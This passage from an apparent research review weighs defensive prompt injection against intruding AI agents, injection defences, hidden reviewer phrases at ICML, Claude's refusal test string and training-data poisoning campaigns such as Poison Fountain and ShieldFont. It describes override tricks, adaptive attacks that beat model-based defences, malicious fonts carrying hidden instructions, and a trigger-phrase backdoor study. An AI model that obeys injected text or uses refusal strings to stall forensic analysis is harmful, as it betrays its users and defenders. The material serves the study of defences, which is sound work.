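These results depend on what the attacker tells the agent. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested the same attack agent with and without a description of the telltale signs of common decoys. The agent correctly identified 19% of the decoys without the description and 97% with it. The signs appeared about equally often in both cases, but without the description, the agent rarely interpreted them as evidence of a decoy.

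With the description, the agent also misidentified a real service as a decoy only 0.7% of the time. The resistant agents in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* became far too suspicious, perhaps because they had to judge any kind of text, while Rouxii could look for precise signs of known programs. A custom decoy without those signs should be harder to recognise.

Intruders can also attack the decoy itself. Cordeiro and colleagues found flaws in popular decoy programs that let an intruder disable one program or falsify another's reports, and they told the maintainers before publishing. Anyone who installs a decoy therefore has one more program to keep up to date.

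### A defence that depends on a flaw

Mantis works only while the attacker's model follows instructions from strangers. Developers are trying to fix this flaw because criminals also use it to take over people's AI assistants. If the developers succeed, attackers who switch to a newer model will be protected from Mantis, even if they know nothing about it. Most people would be better off, but a server owner who had relied on Mantis instead of fixing her server would be exposed.

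*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that even the most robust models remained vulnerable to its strongest attacks. This vulnerability helps criminals more than defenders, because someone attacking an assistant can keep trying until an injection works, while a server's owner may get only one chance against an intruding agent.

The AgentTrap results suggest that injection may remain useful for longer against cheap models. Attackers who target thousands of servers have a reason to use such models, so Mantis might still stop some mass attacks after it stops working against well-funded intruders. Pasquini and colleagues also argued that Mantis would help if it forced attackers to put a person back in charge, because supervision makes attacks slower and more expensive. That argument was good in 2024, but it is weaker against models that recognise injections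 by themselves, because they need less supervision.

False information doesn't depend on the same flaw. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out that current defences look for instructions, so a false claim that contains no instruction gets past them. But it doesn't always mislead the model. The paper cites a test in which eight models reviewed code with planted comments saying it had already passed an audit. The comments didn't significantly change the models' verdicts.

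### Using attackers' phrasing inside an application

An application can also use injection techniques on its own model. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to advertise a product. The model may follow the page's instruction instead of the user's.

*Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (2024) proposed that the application repeat the user's request after the page, using the same tricks as attackers. For example, the added text might tell the model to disregard what came before, or pretend that the model has already dealt with the page's instruction. This should steer the model back to the summary. The paper reported better protection than earlier methods that don't require training the model.

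However, an attacker who knows about the extra text can add an instruction on how to treat whatever comes next. A similar weakness affects *spotlighting*, in which the application marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Spotlighting reduced the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%, but its inventors warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking can imitate it. A secret marking that changes with every request would be harder to imitate.

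*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that didn't fail was ordinary code that checked the model's answers for secrets before the user received them. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The repeated request also relies on the model to protect itself. It can make simple attacks less likely to succeed, but an application that handles passwords or payments also needs checks outside the model.

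### Hidden instructions in peer review

The hidden phrases that ICML used in 2026 to catch AI-written reviews worked better than the attempts to stop hostile agents, since most leading models still complied. The request was harmless, so a model had less reason to refuse it than a decoy's request for its API key. The phrases also served only as evidence, so if a model ignored them, the organisers missed one violation, whereas a hostile agent that ignores an injected instruction may break into a server.

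ICML had two sets of rules, one banning language models and one allowing limited help from them. Reviewers stated their preference, and the organisers applied the ban only to those who had chosen it or accepted either option. ICML's *LLM Policy* exempted accidental use, such as a grammar checker with a language model inside. The hidden phrases mostly avoid flagging this kind of use, because a grammar checker that processes only the finished review never receives the instruction in the paper. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warned that reviewers who broke the rules could have their own papers rejected.

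Agarwal and colleagues describe several safeguards against false accusation besides the random choice of phrases. The organisers didn't use general detectors of AI-written text. The person who checked each match also made sure the reviewer hadn't simply mentioned the hidden instruction. The organisers removed every flagged review, but they banned only 51 of the 506 reviewers from the pool, those with more than half of their reviews flagged. They also stressed that a flag didn't mean the review was bad or the reviewer had bad intentions.

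The method mainly catches people who give the whole PDF to a model and paste its answer into the review form. It misses anyone who rewrites the answer or types in questions about the paper, so the true number of violations was probably higher. It will stop working if models learn to ignore hidden text or warn their users about it. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that researchers had expressed "overwhelming support" and that he had shared the method with NeurIPS.

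### Text that makes a model refuse

Some protectors want a model to stop as soon as it reads their text. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, researchers planted a notice saying that nobody had authorised a security test, and the model refused to continue the attack. They also put an unrelated question about explosives in a login message, which triggered the model's safety training.

Anthropic has published a test string that makes its Claude models refuse, so that developers can check how their software handles a refusal. A website owner can stop Claude from processing a page by putting the string on it. Claude refuses by design, so this defense doesn't depend on a flaw that better training would remove. But Anthropic can withdraw the string at any time, an opponent can delete it before the model reads the page, and there is no reason to expect it to affect other companies' models.

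The string can also help criminals. Security teams use language models to examine suspicious emails and programs. If a criminal's program includes a string that makes the model refuse, the analysis may stop before anyone learns what the program does. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* examines a similar problem, in which somebody plants text in digital evidence to disrupt an AI-assisted investigation.

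A security team can reduce the risk by never treating a model's refusal as a sign that a file is safe. Its software could search for known strings first, then send any file that causes a refusal to a person or a different model. An ordinary program rarely contains a string meant to stop Claude, so finding one would be a reason to investigate. A small company that sends its email through a single model and ignores errors would be much easier to fool.

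### CAPTCHAs that target a model's perception

A CAPTCHA is a test meant to admit people and keep out automated programs. An *adversarial CAPTCHA*, one of the protections that Zhang and colleagues survey, perturbs a picture so that a model misreads it but people can still solve the test. Unlike Mantis, it exploits a difference between how people and models perceive images, so training a model to reject injected instructions doesn't help the model pass.

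The perturbation still has to transfer to whatever model the agent uses, and an opponent can pay a person to solve the test. A CAPTCHA also blocks all agents, including one booking a train ticket for a blind customer. A website that wants to admit useful agents needs another way to identify them, such as an account with a usage limit.

### Harmless agents and authorised testers

Most automated visitors aren't attackers. They include search engines, shopping assistants and programs that check a website for faults. Mantis reduces the risk to them by sending its instruction only after a visitor has exploited the decoy. An authorised security tester might also exploit it, so the owner would have to exempt her own testers or warn them first.

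Text scattered through ordinary files is riskier. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues put it in places that people rarely read, such as the comments in a web page's code, but a company's own AI assistant may read those comments. If a planted notice falsely says that a weakness has been fixed, the assistant could repeat this to an engineer, who might then leave the weakness in place.

Roh and colleagues sent a harmless program to browse each application after the defended attacks. In 117 runs, their system never moved the program to the copy and flagged it as suspicious only twice. But the program only followed links. It didn't log in, search or upload files, all of which can look more like an attack. The system never moves a visitor back from the copy, so a real customer sent there by mistake might place an order in a fake shop and never receive the goods.

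### Misleading an intruder or entering its machine

Owners can usually mislead intruders legally by putting false information on their own servers, and companies have used such decoys for decades. A reverse shell is different because it gives the owner control of somebody else's computer. The main US law on computer crime, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and being attacked first doesn't give the victim authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar prohibition.

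The owner might argue that the agent chose to run the command. But the agent's operator never agreed to give her access, and criminals who trick people into installing remote-control software can't rely on that argument either. She may also access a computer that belongs to someone else, since attackers often work from hijacked machines. Shutting one down could, for example, disrupt a hospital that doesn't know its computer is involved.

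Pasquini and colleagues tested the active version of Mantis only in isolated environments and acknowledged the legal and ethical problems. *Say Shibboleth* describes such methods as a form of hacking back that is not generally applicable. The keys AgentTrap captures are a less clear case, because the agent sends them to the owner's server and she doesn't have to enter another machine to get them. Using a key to log in to the attacker's account would raise the same problem as a reverse shell, but she could report the key to the company that issued it, which could cancel it.

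The tarpit is easier to defend legally because it only wastes time and money. But if it caught a harmless agent, the agent's operator would bear that loss. The tarpit's owner could limit this risk by ending the interaction after a fixed number of steps.

### What to measure on real servers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from practice machines that researchers attacked themselves. A field trial could use several thousand real servers, each running an application with a known weakness and no valuable data. All would use the same rule to detect an intruder, but the organisers would randomly assign each server one of four responses:

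- do nothing
- block the visitor
- give false information and move the visitor to a copy
- send an injected instruction that leads to a tarpit

The organisers would record how many of the real applications attackers broke into, how long this took, and how much computing they appeared to use. Decoys like those in *Say Shibboleth* could help identify the attacking models. Results for each model would show whether injection still works on cheap models after it has failed on the best ones. The organisers should repeat the trial after major model releases and again after publishing the decoys' details, since Rouxii became much better at recognising decoys once it had the signs to look for.

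They should also count how many legitimate visitors, including people's AI assistants, each response affects per million visits. Blocking is cheap and easy to explain to a customer who complains, so there would be little reason to use injected instructions if they prevented no more break-ins than blocking did.

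## Who bears the side effects of defensive poisoning?

A decoy on a private server mostly affects people who try to break in. Poisoned material on a public page can affect anyone who reads the page through software, and anyone who later uses a model trained on it. In 2026, poisoning spread from artists' pictures to ordinary text. Some of the people doing it wanted to keep their own writing out of training sets, while others wanted to make AI models worse in general.

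If a company recognises poisoned material and leaves it out of its training data, writers get what they wanted, as do artists who use Nightshade, but a campaign to damage the company's model fails.

### The campaign to damage models

Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages. A crawler (a program that collects pages) that follows such a link receives an endless supply of code with deliberate errors. Futurism reported that the campaign says on its website that machine intelligence threatens humanity and that it wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A member told The Register that nobody could stop the technology any more, so "what's left is weapons". The member also said that members worked for major US AI companies. Red Hot Cyber puts their number at five. The members are anonymous, so these claims are hard to check.

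In a Hacker News thread, *Poison Fountain* (atomic128, 2026), one user posted a sample of the code. It calculates how large the Earth looks from a satellite, but it gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 km instead of 6,371 km and subtracts the satellite's altitude instead of adding it. At the altitude in the code, the program would try to find an angle whose sine is about 1.08, which doesn't exist, so a developer who ran it would see an error. The wrong radius alone would be harder to catch, because the program would return 68.5 degrees instead of 67 without an error.

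Other groups spread false statements. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a Reddit group about poisoning had 46,000 followers by August, and misinformation groups once got the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on his own website and found Google's Gemini app repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. That is too fast for training, so the chatbot probably found the page through a live web search. Such tricks mislead people who ask the question but do no lasting damage to the model.

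### What 250 documents can do

SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that Poison Fountain drew on research suggesting that poisoning can work with only a small amount of poisoned data. The best-known example is a study that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. The researchers trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted the same backdoor in each. Every poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The models produced gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and behaved normally otherwise.

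The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size tested, even though the largest model trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A hundred documents weren't reliably enough. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data.

This is a serious result for anyone worried about backdoors, but it doesn't show that a poisoning campaign can ruin a deployed model. The planted behaviour appears only after a phrase that ordinary users have no reason to type. The researchers also added the poison directly to the training data, so in their main experiments they didn't test whether it would get past a company's filters or survive the further training that commercial models receive.

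The number of poisoned documents needed probably stayed constant because no clean training data contained the trigger, so none counteracted the poison. A campaign to make models write bad code, however, has to compete with an enormous amount of working code. Nightshade is a closer comparison, and Shan and colleagues found that it needs more poison when there is more clean data about a concept. Poison Fountain's errors also vary from one sample to the next. One participant in atomic128's thread asked how such varied poison could achieve any specific effect, when every poisoned document in the 250-document study was designed to produce the same one.

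### How ShieldFont gives people and machines different text

ShieldFont is a free web font for people who want to protect their own writing. The Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio made it with Playtype, a Danish type foundry. It relies on the fact that people read the letters drawn on a screen, while most scrapers copy the page's source code. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder replaces about a quarter of the words in a passage with decoys of the same grammatical type. "The knight rode his horse into battle" might become "The knight rode his engine into battle".
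2. The website owner puts the version with the decoys in the page's code.
3. The page also loads a font with *glyph substitution* rules. Fonts normally use these to join pairs of letters neatly, but ShieldFont's rules draw the word "horse" wherever the code contains "engine".
4. The visitor's browser applies the rules and shows the original sentence. A scraper that copies only the code gets the decoys.

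ShieldFont's makers report that 55.8% of shielded passages no longer made the original factual claim, according to Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI*. They also ran shielded text through FineWeb-Edu, a filter used to build a large public training set. TechSpot reports that about one in ten of the passages that had passed the filter before shielding still passed afterward, so ShieldFont protects writing mainly by getting it filtered out. If the two results are independent, then out of 1,000 passages that would otherwise have entered the training set, about 900 would be filtered out, 56 would get in with a changed claim, and 44 would get in with their claim intact.

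Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* quotes the font's makers as saying "we do not claim it damages the model that trains on it". They also showed that anyone who downloads the font can work out every word pair from it without error. A scraper can instead take a screenshot of the text and run text recognition on it.

### Readers who depend on the code

Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, read the same page code as scrapers, as do search engines, translation programs and the copy command. Sans AI, a tool that RMIT University in Melbourne launched with the Australian Writers' Guild and an advertising agency, has the same problem more severely. *Sans AI is a font readable by humans but not by AI* (Bledsoe, 2026) describes it as a simple tool for scrambling text. The tool replaces every character with a random code that only that document's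 copy of the font can display as the original character.

| Reader | ShieldFont | Sans AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person looking at the screen | Original text | Original text |
| Scraper that copies the code | Fluent text with wrong words | Meaningless codes |
| Scraper that reads a screenshot | Original text | Original text |
| Screen reader | Decoys, unless the reader unlocks the original | Nothing, in one user's tests |
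| Search and translation | Work from the decoys | May fail |

In The Inclusive Lens' *Sans AI reads fine to AI* (2026), a blind blogger tested Sans AI by opening a sample PDF with VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader. VoiceOver reported "content is empty" in two programs and was silent in a third. The blogger then gave the same file to Claude, which looked at the page as an image and read every word. The blogger tested only one sample, but the result follows from how the tool works. RMIT's page about Sans AI warns of problems with copying, searching and translation but doesn't mention screen readers. RMIT has committed to the main international standard for accessible websites, and The Inclusive Lens argues that any document put through the tool fails that standard.

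ShieldFont's makers have tried to solve the problem by including the original words in encrypted form. To unlock them, the reader's browser must run JavaScript and solve a puzzle, which takes about 2.5 seconds on a desktop computer. The *Live demo* has a notice telling people who use a screen reader, a translator or their own font to uncover the text first. Anyone who copies a protected passage can get a notice instead of the decoys. But when the blogger tried the demo with VoiceOver in Chrome in December 2026, VoiceOver read out nonsense and the blogger found no notice. ShieldFont's makers also acknowledge in the documentation that Safari, the standard browser on iPhones, ignores the instruction that hides the decoys from screen readers.

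A harder puzzle would delay only the readers who need the original, because a scraper would use text recognition instead. Reece (2026), a software developer, called ShieldFont very clever but objected to making the web worse to fight AI. A writer at ericwbailey.website wanted a "Nightshade for text" that wouldn't disrupt screen readers or news feeds, and proposed hiding an instruction that wastes a model's computing time. This doesn't change the words people read, but it works only on models that obey injected instructions.

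Attackers can use fonts in the same way. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025) examines malicious fonts that show people one text on a web page while a language model reads another, which can include instructions to leak private data. Tritium's *Noroboto* applies the trick to legal documents, where a lawyer and her AI assistant could read different text in the same contract. ShieldFont didn't invent this attack, but if thousands of honest websites used such fonts, a mismatch between a page's code and its appearance would be a less useful warning sign.

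### Self-defence or civil disobedience?

ShieldFont's makers told Creative Bloq that they aren't against AI but reject "the idea that publishing is the same as consenting". They said scrapers routinely bypass robots.txt, the file that gives crawlers a website's instructions. The Dieline's *ShieldFont is a Typeface That Poisons AI Crawlers* argues that publishing something for free doesn't give anyone a licence to copy and profit from it.

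Self-defence is a good argument for using ShieldFont against scrapers, since ShieldFont does nothing to a company that doesn't scrape the page. But the argument doesn't justify the harm to blind readers, who haven't taken anything.

Poison Fountain is harder to defend in this way because it doesn't protect any particular work. Website owners could bring it closer to self-defence by disallowing the poisoned pages in robots.txt, so that only crawlers that ignore the file would collect them. But people who use models trained on those pages would still bear some of the harm, as would researchers who download a public dataset that somebody else scraped.

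Some supporters prefer the term civil disobedience, and an essay in The Conversation asked whether data poisoning was a new form of it. The philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent breach of the law that aims to change law or policy. Poison Fountain publishes its aims, but its members are anonymous and the poison works only if companies fail to notice it. The group also tries to damage the technology directly, without first persuading voters or lawmakers. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, doubts that such methods even count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

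TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* objects that the worst harm might fall on hospitals or banks, whose systems often learn from narrower data with fewer checks. When someone in atomic128's thread raised the risk of bad medical advice, another person replied that several people would have to make bad decisions before a model's answer could kill anyone. That is true, and a hospital that relies on an untested model deserves much of the blame. But a poisoner who foresees such an accident is also partly responsible.

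### Can large companies filter poison more easily?

If large companies can filter out poisoned data, poisoning may hurt small developers most and strengthen the companies that its supporters dislike. Commenters in the Hacker News thread said that large laboratories have well-funded data quality teams, which train small test models to check whether new data helps. These companies can also run suspicious code and return to an older version of their data. The comments are anonymous, but the advantage is plausible, especially against errors that appear only when a program runs.

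The ShieldFont results suggest that the gap is smaller for ordinary text. FineWeb-Edu, which is free, removed about nine tenths of the shielded passages that had previously passed. Foerster and colleagues' detector for poisoned pictures also shows that a university team can build a good filter, although they don't share the code with everyone.

Specialist facts may be harder to protect. In 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University replaced 0.001% of a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models repeated more medical errors than clean ones but did as well on standard tests, so a small company relying on those tests wouldn't notice the poisoning. The team caught about 92% of the harmful content by checking the models' answers against a database of medical relationships. A small company could use a similar check if a suitable database existed for its subject.

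None of this directly compares large and small developers. Researchers could give teams with different budgets the same poisoned dataset and measure how much poison each removed, how much good data it lost, and how much the remaining poison harmed its model.

### Is it illegal to remove a protection?

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act forbids circumventing a measure that "effectively controls access to a work". Such a measure must normally require "information, or a process or a treatment", applied with the owner's authority, before anyone can gain access. Glaze fits this definition poorly because anyone can open and view a picture it protects. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a US appeals court compared a similar situation to a house with a lock on the back door and none on the front. In December 2025, a federal court in New York rejected the publisher Ziff Davis's argument that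 OpenAI had circumvented an access control by ignoring robots.txt.

A second rule in the same section covers measures that protect an owner's rights, such as the right to copy. It forbids distributing tools made to circumvent these measures, but it doesn't forbid circumventing them. Publishing a program that removes Glaze is therefore legally riskier than using one. But Glaze interferes with learning the artist's style, which copyright doesn't protect, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying the file. A general image model also has many other uses, so it would be hard to argue that its maker designed it for circumvention.

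ShieldFont has a better claim under the first rule. The law's definition of circumvention includes descrambling a scrambled work, and a browser needs the font to show the original words. A company could answer that the website sends this font to every visitor, and that a screenshot gives the same words without descrambling. US appeals courts also disagree about whether the owner must show a connection with copyright infringement, which could decide a case where the court considers the training itself lawful.

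Article 6 of the European Union's 2001 copyright directive is broader. It forbids the act of circumvention and covers technology, including a "transformation of the work", that is "designed to prevent or restrict acts" the owner hasn't authorised. However, the technology must achieve its protection objective. Courts can't demand perfection, since the law would be unnecessary if protections never failed, but a perturbation that common software removes might not be effective enough. No court in the US or the EU appears to have decided whether removing Glaze, Nightshade or ShieldFont is circumvention.

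### Can publishing poison create liability?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is also an obstacle to hacking back against intruders, separately applies to anyone who knowingly "causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage includes "any impairment to the integrity" of data or a program.

A prosecutor could argue that poisoned pages are information and that a worse model is an impaired program. The website owner would reply that she only published a page, and that the company chose to send a crawler and train on what it found. Her purpose would matter. Poison Fountain's stated wish to inflict damage would help a prosecutor, whereas ShieldFont's makers say they don't claim to damage models. The prosecutor would still have to prove that her poison caused the damage, which would be difficult when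 the training set contains billions of documents.

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, Jonathon Penney, Bruce Schneier and Kendra Albert argued in 2020 that poisoning attacks might be punishable in some parts of the United States and not in others, because courts read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act differently. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*, but that case concerned access to data rather than damage. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a program or the reliability of data, as well as acts that are reckless about whether they will do so. It is unclear whether publishing a page for any crawler to collect is an unauthorised act. No court in either country appears to have ruled on poison published to protect a work or to protest against AI.

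Website owners' duties to disabled people are much better established. RMIT's accessibility procedure refers to Australia's Disability Discrimination Act of 1992 and explicitly covers PDFs, the format in which the blogger found nothing to read. ShieldFont's documentation advises against shielding content covered by accessibility law.
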